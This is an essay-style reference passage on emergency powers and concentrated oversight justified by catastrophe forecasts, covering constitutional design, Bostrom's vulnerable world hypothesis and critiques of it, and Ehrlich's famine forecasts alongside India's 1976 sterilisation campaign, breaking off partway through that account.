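# Emergency powers justified by catastrophe forecasts that turn out wrong

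## What the dispute is about

Governments have often claimed unusual powers because experts warned of a catastrophe, such as a famine, a nuclear war, an epidemic or the misuse of some new technology. The argument is that ordinary government is too slow or too divided to prevent the disaster, so someone should hold more power than the law normally allows, either while the danger lasts or permanently. In several well-known cases the authorities accepted some version of this argument and the catastrophe did not come. Critics take the failed forecast as proof that the powers were unnecessary, and often as a reason to distrust the next forecast. Defenders reply that precautions can be justified even if the disaster never happens, and that some disasters don't happen because people acted to prevent them.

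The premise about slow government applies to emergency powers in general. Defense One's *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (2018) says they are based on the idea that ordinary powers may not suffice in a crisis and that changing the law may take too long. A forecast makes this argument harder to check. Anyone can see that a river has flooded, but the case for emergency powers to deal with a disaster ten years away rests on the people who predict it.

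Emergency powers are legal authority to act outside ordinary limits while a declared danger lasts. A president might use them to ban travel between provinces until an epidemic ends. Concentrated oversight is control of an activity by one national or global authority, with or without a declared emergency. For example, one agency might have the sole power to license laboratories to keep the smallpox virus.

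### Forecasts and the two errors

A forecast is a statement of what will happen by some date, or how probable it is, such as "famine will kill ten million people before 1980". A projection is a statement of what would happen if stated conditions continued, for example that a population growing by 2 percent a year will double in 35 years. If growth slows, a forecast that the population will double by a given year turns out false, but the projection remains correct because it applies only if growth stays at 2 percent. A minister who mistakes a projection for a forecast assumes, without noticing, that the stated conditions will continue.

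A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it. For example, doctors warn that the hospitals will be full by March, the public stays at home, and the beds are empty when March comes. In a false alarm, by contrast, people act on a warning of a danger that would not have come in any case, as when a town evacuates below a volcano that was never going to erupt. The opposite error is a miss, a catastrophe for which no adequate warning was given or heeded, such as an eruption while the town is still full.

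| | The catastrophe would have come without action | The catastrophe would not have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **The authorities act on a warning** | Sound alarm: action may prevent or soften the disaster | False alarm: people bear the cost of the powers and gain no protection |
| **Nobody warns, or the authorities do not act** | Miss: the disaster arrives and finds people unprepared | Sound inaction: no disaster, and no cost from emergency powers |

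The columns describe what would have happened without action, which nobody can observe once the authorities have acted. Whether they prevented a disaster or responded to a false alarm, no disaster occurs and the response has to be paid for. Much of the disagreement over particular cases is about which of the two boxes in the upper row they belong in.

When forecasts are imperfect, a government that responds to weaker warnings tends to have fewer misses but more false alarms. It should take an emergency measure when the probability of catastrophe is above the action threshold, the level beyond which the measure is expected to do more good than harm. If closing a port is worth the disruption whenever the chance of plague aboard the ships exceeds one in twenty, the threshold for closing it is one in twenty. Burning the ships would do more harm, so its threshold would be higher.

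Forecasters often estimate the probability by counting earlier cases. The set of cases they count is called a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the estimate. Someone weighing a demographer's warning of famine could compare it with earlier famine warnings or with all expert warnings of disaster, and the share that came true may be quite different in the two.

### Three questions inside one

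People who ask whether an emergency measure was justified may want to know whether the decision-makers deserve blame, whether the decision was right when they made it, or whether the powers should continue. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

How much blame people deserve depends on their motives, honesty and care. A prime minister who declares an emergency to put off an election deserves blame even if the evidence happened to warrant the declaration. A health officer who misreads a confusing set of figures in the middle of the night may have made the wrong decision but deserve very little blame. How the decision turned out is a separate question, though it tends to influence how people judge the person who made it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich supported compulsory sterilisation in India because of a forecast of overpopulation that failed. A character in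 a dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* describes his support as "bad, not wrong", meaning that it turned out terribly but Ehrlich did his best with what he knew. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, rejects the character's closing defence of such campaigners as good people who miscalculated, and admits that the problem bothers him.

A decision was justified at the time if it was right given the evidence the decision-maker had or should have gathered, whatever happened later. A captain who turns back because of a reliable storm warning makes the right decision even if the storm never comes. Evidence that should have been gathered counts because a government could otherwise use its own ignorance as an excuse. If a week's work would have shown that the grain stores were full, a minister who skipped that work cannot defend the decision by saying that the shortage looked real.

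Judges apply a similar standard. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), men whom the British government had detained without charge as suspected terrorists argued before the European Court of Human Rights that there had been no real emergency when the government suspended their right to liberty in 2001, before al-Qaeda had attacked on British soil. The judges answered that a state need not wait for disaster to strike, and that a court should assess the threat primarily on the facts known when the state suspended the right. A court may also consider later information, and the judges cited the London bombings of July 2005 as confirmation that the danger had been real. Although they accepted that there was an emergency, they found that the detentions breached the right to liberty because the law applied only to foreigners, while the threat also came from British nationals.

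Whether the powers should continue depends on present facts, so even a sound original decision offers limited help. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) concerned rent control in Washington, which Congress had introduced in 1919 when war work filled the city with new residents. The landlords argued that the housing shortage had ended by 1922. Justice Holmes wrote for the court that judges owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts, but that a declaration about the future "can be no more than prophecy". He added that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, "even though valid when passed". On that reasoning, a government may have been right to take a power even if it should no longer keep it.

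### What emergency powers contain

Most countries' constitutions provide for emergencies in advance. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of constitutions have such provisions, up from less than 60 percent in 1850. The final report of the International Law Association's committee on human rights in times of emergency gives a similar figure for 2021, 166 of 180 constitutions. Governments use these clauses regularly. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds during the Covid-19 pandemic. The counts of constitutional clauses leave out emergency powers that exist only in ordinary statutes. This omission matters for the United States because its constitution, as Defense One notes, has no comprehensive separate regime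 for emergencies.

Bjørnskov and Voigt list six matters that any set of emergency provisions has to settle, at least implicitly: what conditions permit a declaration, who declares the emergency, who ends it, who checks that the government's methods are legal, who wields the powers, and what those powers are.

The conditions for an emergency power set its trigger, the finding that must be made before the power can be used. Under the Siracusa Principles, an interpretation of the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, a state may suspend treaty rights only when it faces an exceptional and "actual or imminent danger which threatens the life of the nation" (in the text reproduced by the Carter Center). National triggers vary and have grown broader. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that 31.9 percent of emergency constitutions named war or aggression as a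 ground in 1950, and 48.6 percent did in 2017. Over the same period, the share naming disasters rose from 6.9 to 37.6 percent, and the share using the broad phrase "general danger" rose from 16.7 to 25.7 percent. Prediction is not a separate ground, so a government that wants to act on a forecast has to fit it under one of these headings, and a more distant disaster is harder to describe as imminent.

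Usually one person declares the emergency. The head of state could do so under 59 percent of emergency constitutions in 1950 and 81 percent in 2017. Another body, most often a chamber of the legislature, had to approve the declaration under 44 percent of them in 1950 and 56 percent in 2017. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) write as members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They would prefer that parliament itself declare the emergency, or that the executive's declaration take effect only once parliament approves it. They make an exception for very urgent cases, in which the declaration should go to parliament immediately afterwards.

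An emergency declaration commonly allows the executive to restrict movement, ban assemblies and strikes, censor the press and use soldiers at home. It may also let police search houses without a warrant. About two-thirds of constitutions permit the suspension of at least some rights, a share that has hardly changed since 1950. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt also found rules that let governments raise forced loans or collect taxes early, and others that keep a government in office. Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency. They scored each constitution from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for no effective limits. Democracies and autocracies both averaged 0.31. The scores cover only the constitutional texts, and an autocrat may find it easier to ignore the limits in them.

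An emergency power can end through an automatic deadline, a vote, or a finding that the danger has passed. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed. The Washington rent law of 1919 had a two-year sunset clause, and Congress extended the law in 1921 and 1922. By 2017, nearly 36 percent of constitutions limited an emergency to a fixed period and required the legislature's consent to extend it, up from just under 19 percent in 1979. In an essay on terrorism, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the stricter rule that the longer an emergency lasts, the larger the parliamentary majority needed to extend it. In the French tradition, the legislature supervises the use of emergency powers during the emergency, while in the British tradition the courts do so, generally only after it is over.

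### A national emergency and a permanent authority

Emergency powers presuppose that normal life will return. Alivizatos and colleagues treat a state of emergency as temporary by definition, and hold that a government must end it as soon as ordinary powers can cope. They would also not allow emergency rule for threats that no society can fully eradicate, such as common crime or sporadic terrorism, though they concede that nobody can draw the line in the abstract. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) likewise defends short-term measures but opposes permanent restrictions, partly because emergency measures tend to outlast the need for them. The European Court of Human Rights is more permissive about duration, and has accepted that an emergency can last for many years, as in Northern Ireland.

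A danger that comes from knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, does not pass the way a flood or a riot does, because people keep the knowledge. Those who fear such dangers therefore tend to ask for concentrated oversight with no end date, and sometimes for a single world authority, since a ban in one country does little if the work can move to another. This is a larger request than a state of emergency, and the case for a temporary power does not automatically support it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction even to rent control when it first upheld the Washington law in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), holding that Congress could control rents for a time even if the same controls might have been unacceptable if permanent.

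A failed forecast also affects the two arrangements differently. If a government takes powers because it expects famine by next winter, and winter passes with the granaries full, the reason for the powers is gone unless the government can show a new danger. This is true whether the forecast was wrong or the powers prevented the famine. A permanent authority usually rests on the claim that the danger is present every year, and quiet years weaken that claim only slowly. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, fifty years would pass without one about 60 percent of the time. Even if a prediction of war by a certain year fails, the yearly risk may be much the same as before.

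The slow pace of the evidence is a problem for the other side of the argument too, because if a permanent authority rests on a mistake, decades may pass before anyone can show it. After a national emergency ends, people can see how the country fares without the powers, and they can also compare it with countries that never declared one. Neither comparison is possible under a permanent world authority. Unless its founders provide for its removal, no parliament or court outside it would have the power to end it.

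## The argument from a forecast danger to concentrated power

The same five premises support a request for emergency powers and a request for concentrated oversight, the two forms that concentrated power usually takes. Few advocates state all five, but the conclusion needs each of them:

1. The danger is grave and probable.
2. Ordinary institutions will not avert it.
3. Concentrated power would avert it, or make it much less likely.
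4. The harm done by that power is smaller than the harm it would avert.
5. No milder measure would do.

Someone who believes the forecast can therefore still oppose the power, for instance because a milder measure would work.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe under ordinary government, *L* the harm the catastrophe would do, *r* the share of the risk that concentrated power would remove, and *C* the harm done by the power itself. The power does more good than harm if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the action threshold for *p* is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). Suppose an epidemic would kill 100 million people, and concentrated power would halve the risk but do harm equal to a million deaths. The threshold is then 2 percent. Now suppose a milder measure would remove 40 percent of the risk and do a tenth of the harm. Concentrated power would remove only another 10 percent of the original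 risk and do extra harm equal to 900,000 deaths, so the probability would have to be above 9 percent, rather than 2 percent, for it to be the better choice. This calculation puts deaths and lost liberties on one scale, which many people would refuse to do.

### The scarcity writers

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought childbearing worked the same way in a welfare state, where everyone shares the cost of large families. He expected appeals to conscience to fail, because people who heeded them would have fewer children than people who did not. He proposed mutual coercion, meaning restrictions that a majority of the people affected agree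 to impose on themselves, as they do with taxes.

The political scientists Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, see authoritarian leanings in "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable", a heading in Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". The heading is harsh, but a majority can pass harsh laws by ordinary means. Hardin's pasture example shows why people who act separately may ruin something they share. It gives no reason to think that an elected parliament would fail to stop them or that a ruler without a parliament would succeed.

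Other writers of the period supplied that step. The political scientist William Ophuls alluded to Thomas Hobbes in the title of his essay *Leviathan or Oblivion?* (1973). Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that people should accept any ruler strong enough to end a war of all against all. Ophuls argued that ecological scarcity would make a strong ruler necessary again, because only a highly coercive government could make people live within the earth's limits. The economist Robert Heilbroner reached a similar view more reluctantly in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974). He considered population growth, nuclear war and the environmental limits to industry, and doubted that democracies could persuade their citizens to accept the sacrifices ahead. He expected more authoritarian governments to replace them.

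### Safety as the first condition of legitimacy

A more recent version of the argument starts from what makes a government legitimate. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy is a government's ability to keep its citizens safe, which includes access to food, water and shelter, relief after disasters, and defence against invasion. Contingent legitimacy is the use of power in ways that the people subject to it can accept, and their standards change over time. Robert Filmer, a contemporary of Hobbes, thought rulers had to trace their descent from Adam, while most people now expect elections and individual rights.

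A government can ordinarily provide both safety and rights. If an emergency brings them into conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people must be alive to enjoy democracy or rights. Forecasts matter to this argument because he counts future safety too. A government that is destroying its ability to protect people later already lacks foundational legitimacy, even if its citizens are at peace and well fed today.

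Mittiga applies the argument to climate change, which he thinks may already be grave enough to threaten foundational legitimacy. If democratic procedures or individual rights stand in the way of urgent action, he argues, a government may be justified in relaxing them. It might restrict meat-eating, censor climate disinformation, or take over energy companies. It might also bar candidates with ties to polluting industries, and set up bodies that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax.

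Mittiga argues that emergency powers must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. A government also cannot justify them by a danger it created itself. His example is Chile in 2019, where police violence against students protesting about metro fares set off much larger protests, and the government responded with martial law. He presents his argument as a warning to act before such powers become necessary, and he denies that good climate policy alone could make a fully authoritarian state legitimate. He concludes only that a government may use such powers if nothing else will work, and he leaves open whether anything else will.

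### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than good policy.

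Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. A government could ban research in physics, but the method would leak or scientists abroad would discover it independently. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen.

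The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

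- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

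Easy mass destruction is only one way the world could be vulnerable. A new weapon might give a great advantage to whichever state struck first. Millions of people might each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm could be disastrous, as in a far worse version of global warming. An experiment that everyone thought safe might carry a hidden risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output. Global governance would mean the power to make states cooperate when their failure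 to do so would devastate civilisation, a broader version of what scientists proposed for atomic weapons after 1945.

His support for these measures is heavily qualified. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for the powers, meaning a reason in their favour that other considerations may outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, because he considers them well known, and does not judge whether the powers would be justified on balance. He suggests that one might begin with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

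Bostrom is less cautious elsewhere in his argument. He points out that a dangerous discovery could be used within hours or days, so the surveillance system might have to exist before anyone knew what it was for. He suggests that a state could build it in advance and keep it mostly unused. He also accepts that, on the hypothesis alone, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary order on everyone else. A government that followed this reasoning would not need to wait for a forecast of any particular disaster before acting.

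### Time to make laws

Lazar and Wallace accept that climate change is grave and urgent but deny that it is an emergency. They argue that anyone can call a situation a crisis, but an emergency exists in law only when the proper authority finds that it needs special powers. To support that finding, the danger must be sudden and temporary as well as urgent, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change has developed over decades and will last for many more. "There is time to make laws", they write. In their view, people who want emergency powers for climate change believe that democracies *will* not act, rather than that they *cannot*, and overriding voters for that reason means rejecting democracy.

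In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) agrees that emergency powers must be necessary but sees no reason why the danger has to be sudden or brief. He imagines scientists discovering an asteroid that is highly likely to hit the earth by the end of the century. Countries could prevent or reduce the damage if they began sweeping joint action at once and continued it for decades. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency and that climate change closely resembles it.

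The asteroid example shows that a distant danger can require immediate action, but not that the action requires emergency powers. A programme lasting decades would need budgets and laws that parliaments could pass in the ordinary way. Mittiga's case is stronger if parliaments refuse, because a country whose parliament could pass the laws but never does is as exposed as one whose parliament cannot meet. The remaining disagreement is about whether voters are entitled to make that mistake. Lazar and Wallace think they are, at least in the sense that nobody may use emergency powers to get around them. Mittiga thinks a government's duty to protect people can come first.

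The dispute over Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether the danger is probable at all. The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted that many people in the technology industry believed individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means, but he had never seen a data series showing this trend. He later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

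This evidence can change estimates of how probable a black ball is, but it cannot rule one out. Bostrom's argument does not need a steady trend, because a single discovery could break with everything before it. In his example, nuclear weapons would have gone from impossible to easy within a few years. Without a trend, however, it is hard to say whether the probability is 50 percent or one in a million, and Bostrom himself makes the strength of his conclusion depend on that number. Hanson also doubts that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a good basis for policy. A disaster that only a world government could cause is as easy to imagine as one that only a world government could prevent.

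### Whether authoritarian states do better

The claim that concentrated power would succeed where ordinary government fails can be partly tested, since some authoritarian states already have climate policies. In his 2021 article, Mittiga wrote that nearly all wealthy democracies had failed to respond adequately, while various poorer authoritarian states had put strict climate policies into effect. He left open which system performs better overall. Lazar and Wallace observe that the four works he cited on that question all contain evidence in favour of democracies, particularly those with little corruption. In Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis*, Wallace called the authoritarian record "if anything" worse.

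In *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015), one of those four works, Dan Coby Shahar argues that even a capable and well-meaning elite would be unlikely to handle an environmental crisis better than a democracy. A government that ignores its citizens administers the country less effectively, and authoritarian governments have responded by involving citizens more in politics. This makes them more effective, but they lose some of their supposed advantage, the freedom to ignore what citizens want.

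Lazar and Wallace give examples of what can go wrong when officials answer only to their superiors. Some Chinese officials switch off air-quality monitors when pollution rises, or place them in clean areas, and some local authorities falsify their figures. The central government may then believe its orders are working. Democracies can also ignore local knowledge, as British Columbia did when it sidelined the expertise of the Tsilhqot'in Nation in its response to wildfires. But the Tsilhqot'in could demand an account from the provincial government, and their pressure helped bring about a system in which the two share emergency management.

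Mittiga replied that almost no kind of government has done nearly enough, and that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for democracies or authoritarian states. Corruption and economic development seem to matter more. He also denied claiming that authoritarian states had succeeded where democracies failed, although the contrast in his 2021 article comes close to that claim. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, the political scientists Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) agree with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but do not think the type of government is the main constraint on climate policy.

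If neither system has a clear advantage, the case for authoritarian measures fails, because its supporters have to show that the measures would probably work. Mittiga accepts this burden by requiring that the measures have a reasonable chance of success. Also, as Lazar and Wallace point out, one country cannot stop climate change by suspending its citizens' rights unless other large emitters act too, so it could not claim that the suspension was necessary. This objection does not apply to a world authority, but such an authority has no record to examine.

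Mittiga now prefers an alternative to both systems that combines disruptive protest with citizens' assemblies, which would have legal authority and ideally be chosen by lot. He considers this more democratic than existing Western government, though he admits that some people would regard the resulting restrictions as authoritarian.

### The harm done by the remedy

A precaution can do more damage than the danger it was meant to prevent. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study global catastrophes will recommend measures that do more harm than good. They argue that risk assessments should include this danger alongside the original one, as climate change assessments already do.

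Some critics argue that governments have a "Stomp Reflex", a habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority and shield it from scrutiny. These critics fear that the threat of human extinction could excuse almost anything, and that an aspiring autocrat could use Bostrom's paper to justify permanent surveillance. They also doubt that the surveillance would work, because they find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and because the powerful states, military industries and large technology firms that create the most dangerous technologies often control the surveillance systems too. If they are right, the harm is larger and the benefit smaller than advocates suppose, and both differences raise the action threshold.

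Cremer and Kemp go too far in calling surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", because he declines to say whether the world should adopt them. He also discusses the danger of oppression and possible safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of a system and hiding information that officials don't need. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times could even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it replaced a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise build during a crisis. He admits that it is unclear how likely such safeguards are to work. But Cremer and Kemp are right that his reason for the powers cannot settle the matter by itself, because calculating a measure's threshold requires knowing its harms as well as its benefits.

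Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to a mob during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. This fictional example shows that such a reaction is conceivable, but it isn't evidence of how common the reaction is.

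### Milder measures

Bostrom considers several milder measures and argues that none offers general protection. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but someone else may rediscover it. Controls on materials work for uranium but would fail for items as common as glass and batteries.

Bostrom gives a numerical argument against relying on efforts to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. If one such person is enough to devastate civilisation, cutting their number from a thousand to five hundred does little good. Nobody knows how many it would take, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that one, ten and a hundred are about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers that number by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty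 covers three to six orders, the risk falls by roughly 5 to 10 percent, which matches his estimate. The same arithmetic weakens Ćirković's warning, because a surveillance state that doubled the number of would-be destroyers would add only about as much risk as halving it would remove.

Cremer and Kemp ask why societies should not stop developing the most dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile uses of environmental modification, which followed American attempts to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons. Bostrom calls stopping *all* technological development unrealistic and extremely costly. Cremer and Kemp criticize him for dismissing bans in these terms, but he supports restraint in particular fields, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. He would also speed up protective technologies, such as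 systems for detecting disease outbreaks, so that they arrive before the weapons they guard against.

Banning the right research requires knowing which research is dangerous. Ćirković therefore proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers could identify a black ball before anyone draws it. He would add this map to Bostrom's measures, and concedes that nobody is close to having one. Targeted bans look adequate for dangers that people can recognise early and that depend on scarce equipment. They would not stop a cheap weapon that nobody foresaw, and Bostrom's argument for general surveillance is strongest in that case.

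### What a failed forecast removes

When a predicted catastrophe does not happen, the premise that it was grave and probable loses support, though how much depends on what the forecaster said. A good harvest refutes a forecast of certain famine but not one that gave famine a 30 percent chance, although a series of 30 percent forecasts with no famine would count against the forecaster.

The argument compares the harm the power averts with the harm it does. The forecast affects only the estimate of harm averted, which was zero if the forecast was a false alarm. People can measure the harm done by the power better afterwards. The premise that no milder measure would work also rests partly on the forecast, because advocates often reject milder measures as too slow. Once the deadline has passed without a disaster, there may be time to try them. Extra time does not help a measure that would have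 failed at any speed, such as threatening a person who wants to die.

A false alarm is not evidence about whether ordinary institutions would fail in a real emergency or whether concentrated power would succeed. If no famine was coming, a parliament that did nothing has not shown that it could handle one, nor has a ruler who took emergency powers shown that they work. But if the danger was real and ordinary institutions averted it, the forecaster was right about the danger and wrong to think that only unusual powers could prevent it.

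A wrong forecast would damage some of these theories more than others. Hardin's pasture example depends on the herdsmen's incentives and would be just as instructive if no famine had ever threatened. Ophuls's and Heilbroner's arguments are more vulnerable, because they expected scarcity severe enough to overwhelm democratic government. Mittiga's principle that safety comes first would survive a mistaken climate forecast, but no government could use that forecast to justify new restrictions. Bostrom gives no date by which a black ball must appear, so he can't be proved wrong by a year without one.

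## Population forecasts and compulsory birth control in India and China

Hardin, Ophuls and Heilbroner wrote about how scarcity would affect government, but gave few dates. Two American bestsellers of the late 1960s made dated forecasts and recommended harsh measures based on them. Within a decade or so, India had sterilised millions of people under emergency rule, and China was about to restrict most couples to one child. Historians disagree about how much the forecasts influenced either policy.

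### Famine by 1975

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, forecast that several poor countries would be in a food crisis by 1975. Their populations were growing faster than their harvests, and they could not pay for the imports they would need. Only the United States had a history of giving away wheat on a large scale, and it could not feed everyone even if it farmed all its land. The Paddocks proposed triage, the battlefield practice of sorting the wounded. America would send no food to countries that could manage alone or to those the Paddocks considered beyond saving, including India and Egypt. They knew that hunger in the abandoned countries would immediately get worse.

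In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) praised the Paddocks' courage and adopted a version of their triage. He wrote in the prologue that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He was less definite in the next chapter, where he wrote that optimists expected the existing misery to last perhaps two more decades, while pessimists expected massive famines, possibly in the early 1970s and certainly by the early 1980s. He thought the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised planning as if they were right. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft from his lecture notes in about three weeks because the head of the Sierra Club hoped a quick book might influence the 1968 election.

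The evidence came largely from 1965 and 1966, when harvests failed in much of the developing world. In 1966 the average person had 2 percent less to eat, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Production recovered in 1967, but Ehrlich attributed this mostly to good weather and thought it too early to judge the new varieties of wheat and rice. He quoted Raymond Ewell, who did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980, though it might manage by 1990. Critics often misattribute Ewell's sentence to Ehrlich. Ehrlich also quoted Louis Bean, who gave odds of two to one that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

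Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In a later edition, he replaced the incentives and penalties with changes in Americans' values but kept the compulsion. Sripati Chandrasekhar, the demographer then in charge of India's family planning ministry, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought Washington should have pressed the Indian government to do it and sent doctors, helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". By 1971 he was urging governments to make it a crime to have more than two children, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*.

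In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich considered the possibility that he was wrong. He borrowed Pascal's argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. He argued that population control would save the world if the forecast was right, and would still leave people better fed, better housed and happier if it was wrong. This assumes that population control does no harm, in which case even the slightest chance of famine would justify it. Yet Ehrlich left out the harm he had described about thirty pages earlier, when he compared population control to cancer surgery and warned of intense pain and of decisions that would seem brutal and heartless.

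### What happened instead

The population did grow much as Ehrlich expected. It doubled from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, which took 43 years rather than the 37 given in his book. Growth was at its peak of about 2.1 percent a year when the book came out and had fallen to about 1.1 percent by 2018.

Ehrlich's forecast of deaths was far too high. Even 200 million deaths in a decade, the minimum for "hundreds of millions", would have meant 20 million a year, nearly six times his minimum estimate of 3.5 million starvation deaths for 1968. In a world of about four billion people, that would have added 5 deaths per thousand to an annual death rate of about 13 per thousand, too large a rise for gaps in the statistics to hide. Instead, the rate fell to about 10 per thousand in the late 1980s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in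 total during the 1970s, and war or bad government contributed heavily to most of these famines.

In 2010 the United Nations still counted 925 million undernourished people. But their share of the population of developing countries had fallen from about a third when Ehrlich wrote to about 16 percent, and the average person had roughly a quarter more to eat.

India's population grew by roughly 180 million between 1967 and 1980, close to what Ewell had forecast, but he was wrong about food. New seeds, fertiliser and irrigation helped Indian farmers pass Bean's upper limit in the 1969–70 season and harvest about 108 million tons of grain the following year.

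### Sterilisation under India's Emergency

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament, and opposition leaders called mass protests to make her resign. On 25 June the president, on her advice, proclaimed an emergency because of "internal disturbance", a ground the constitution then allowed. The emergency was not declared over population, so no one ever had to establish that population growth was an emergency. Her government jailed opponents without trial, censored the press, and suspended the right to go to court to enforce basic liberties.

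India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and some states had already paid men to have vasectomies at large temporary camps. In 1974 the health minister, Karan Singh, led India's delegation to a United Nations conference, where it called development the best contraceptive. In April 1976 he announced a new policy, saying the country could not wait for education and economic growth to bring the birth rate down. The policy raised payments to people who accepted sterilisation and tied 8 percent of central aid for the states' development plans to their family planning results. It also left the states free to make sterilisation compulsory, though the government did not do so nationally because it doubted that it had the clinics and staff to enforce such a law. Maharashtra's legislature approved a bill to require sterilisation after a third child, but the president never assented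 to it.

Parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment to the constitution in late 1976, while many opposition members were in prison. It added "population control and family planning" to the subjects on which both the national parliament and the states can make laws, which would have given a national sterilisation law a clear legal basis. But the amendment took effect only in January 1977, after surgeons had done most of the operations, including about 1.7 million in September 1976 alone. The campaign therefore ran without any law that ordered people to be sterilised.

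India's sterilisation campaign ran on quotas. The central government set targets for the states, ambitious chief ministers raised them, and officials divided them among districts, police stations, schools and railway offices. The prime minister's younger son Sanjay, who held no government post, made family planning one of his causes, and officials competed to please him. In Uttar Pradesh, the state's most senior civil servant warned staff that he would stop their salaries and suspend them if they missed their monthly targets. A village teacher might have to bring in several men for vasectomies to get paid. Elsewhere, officials withheld licences, loans, irrigation water or housing from people who could not show a sterilisation certificate. Demsas (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that some made ration cards depend on sterilisation. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, who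 studied the files of a Delhi housing office for *Unsettling Memories* (2003), found that people who needed a plot could also qualify by paying someone poorer to have the operation.

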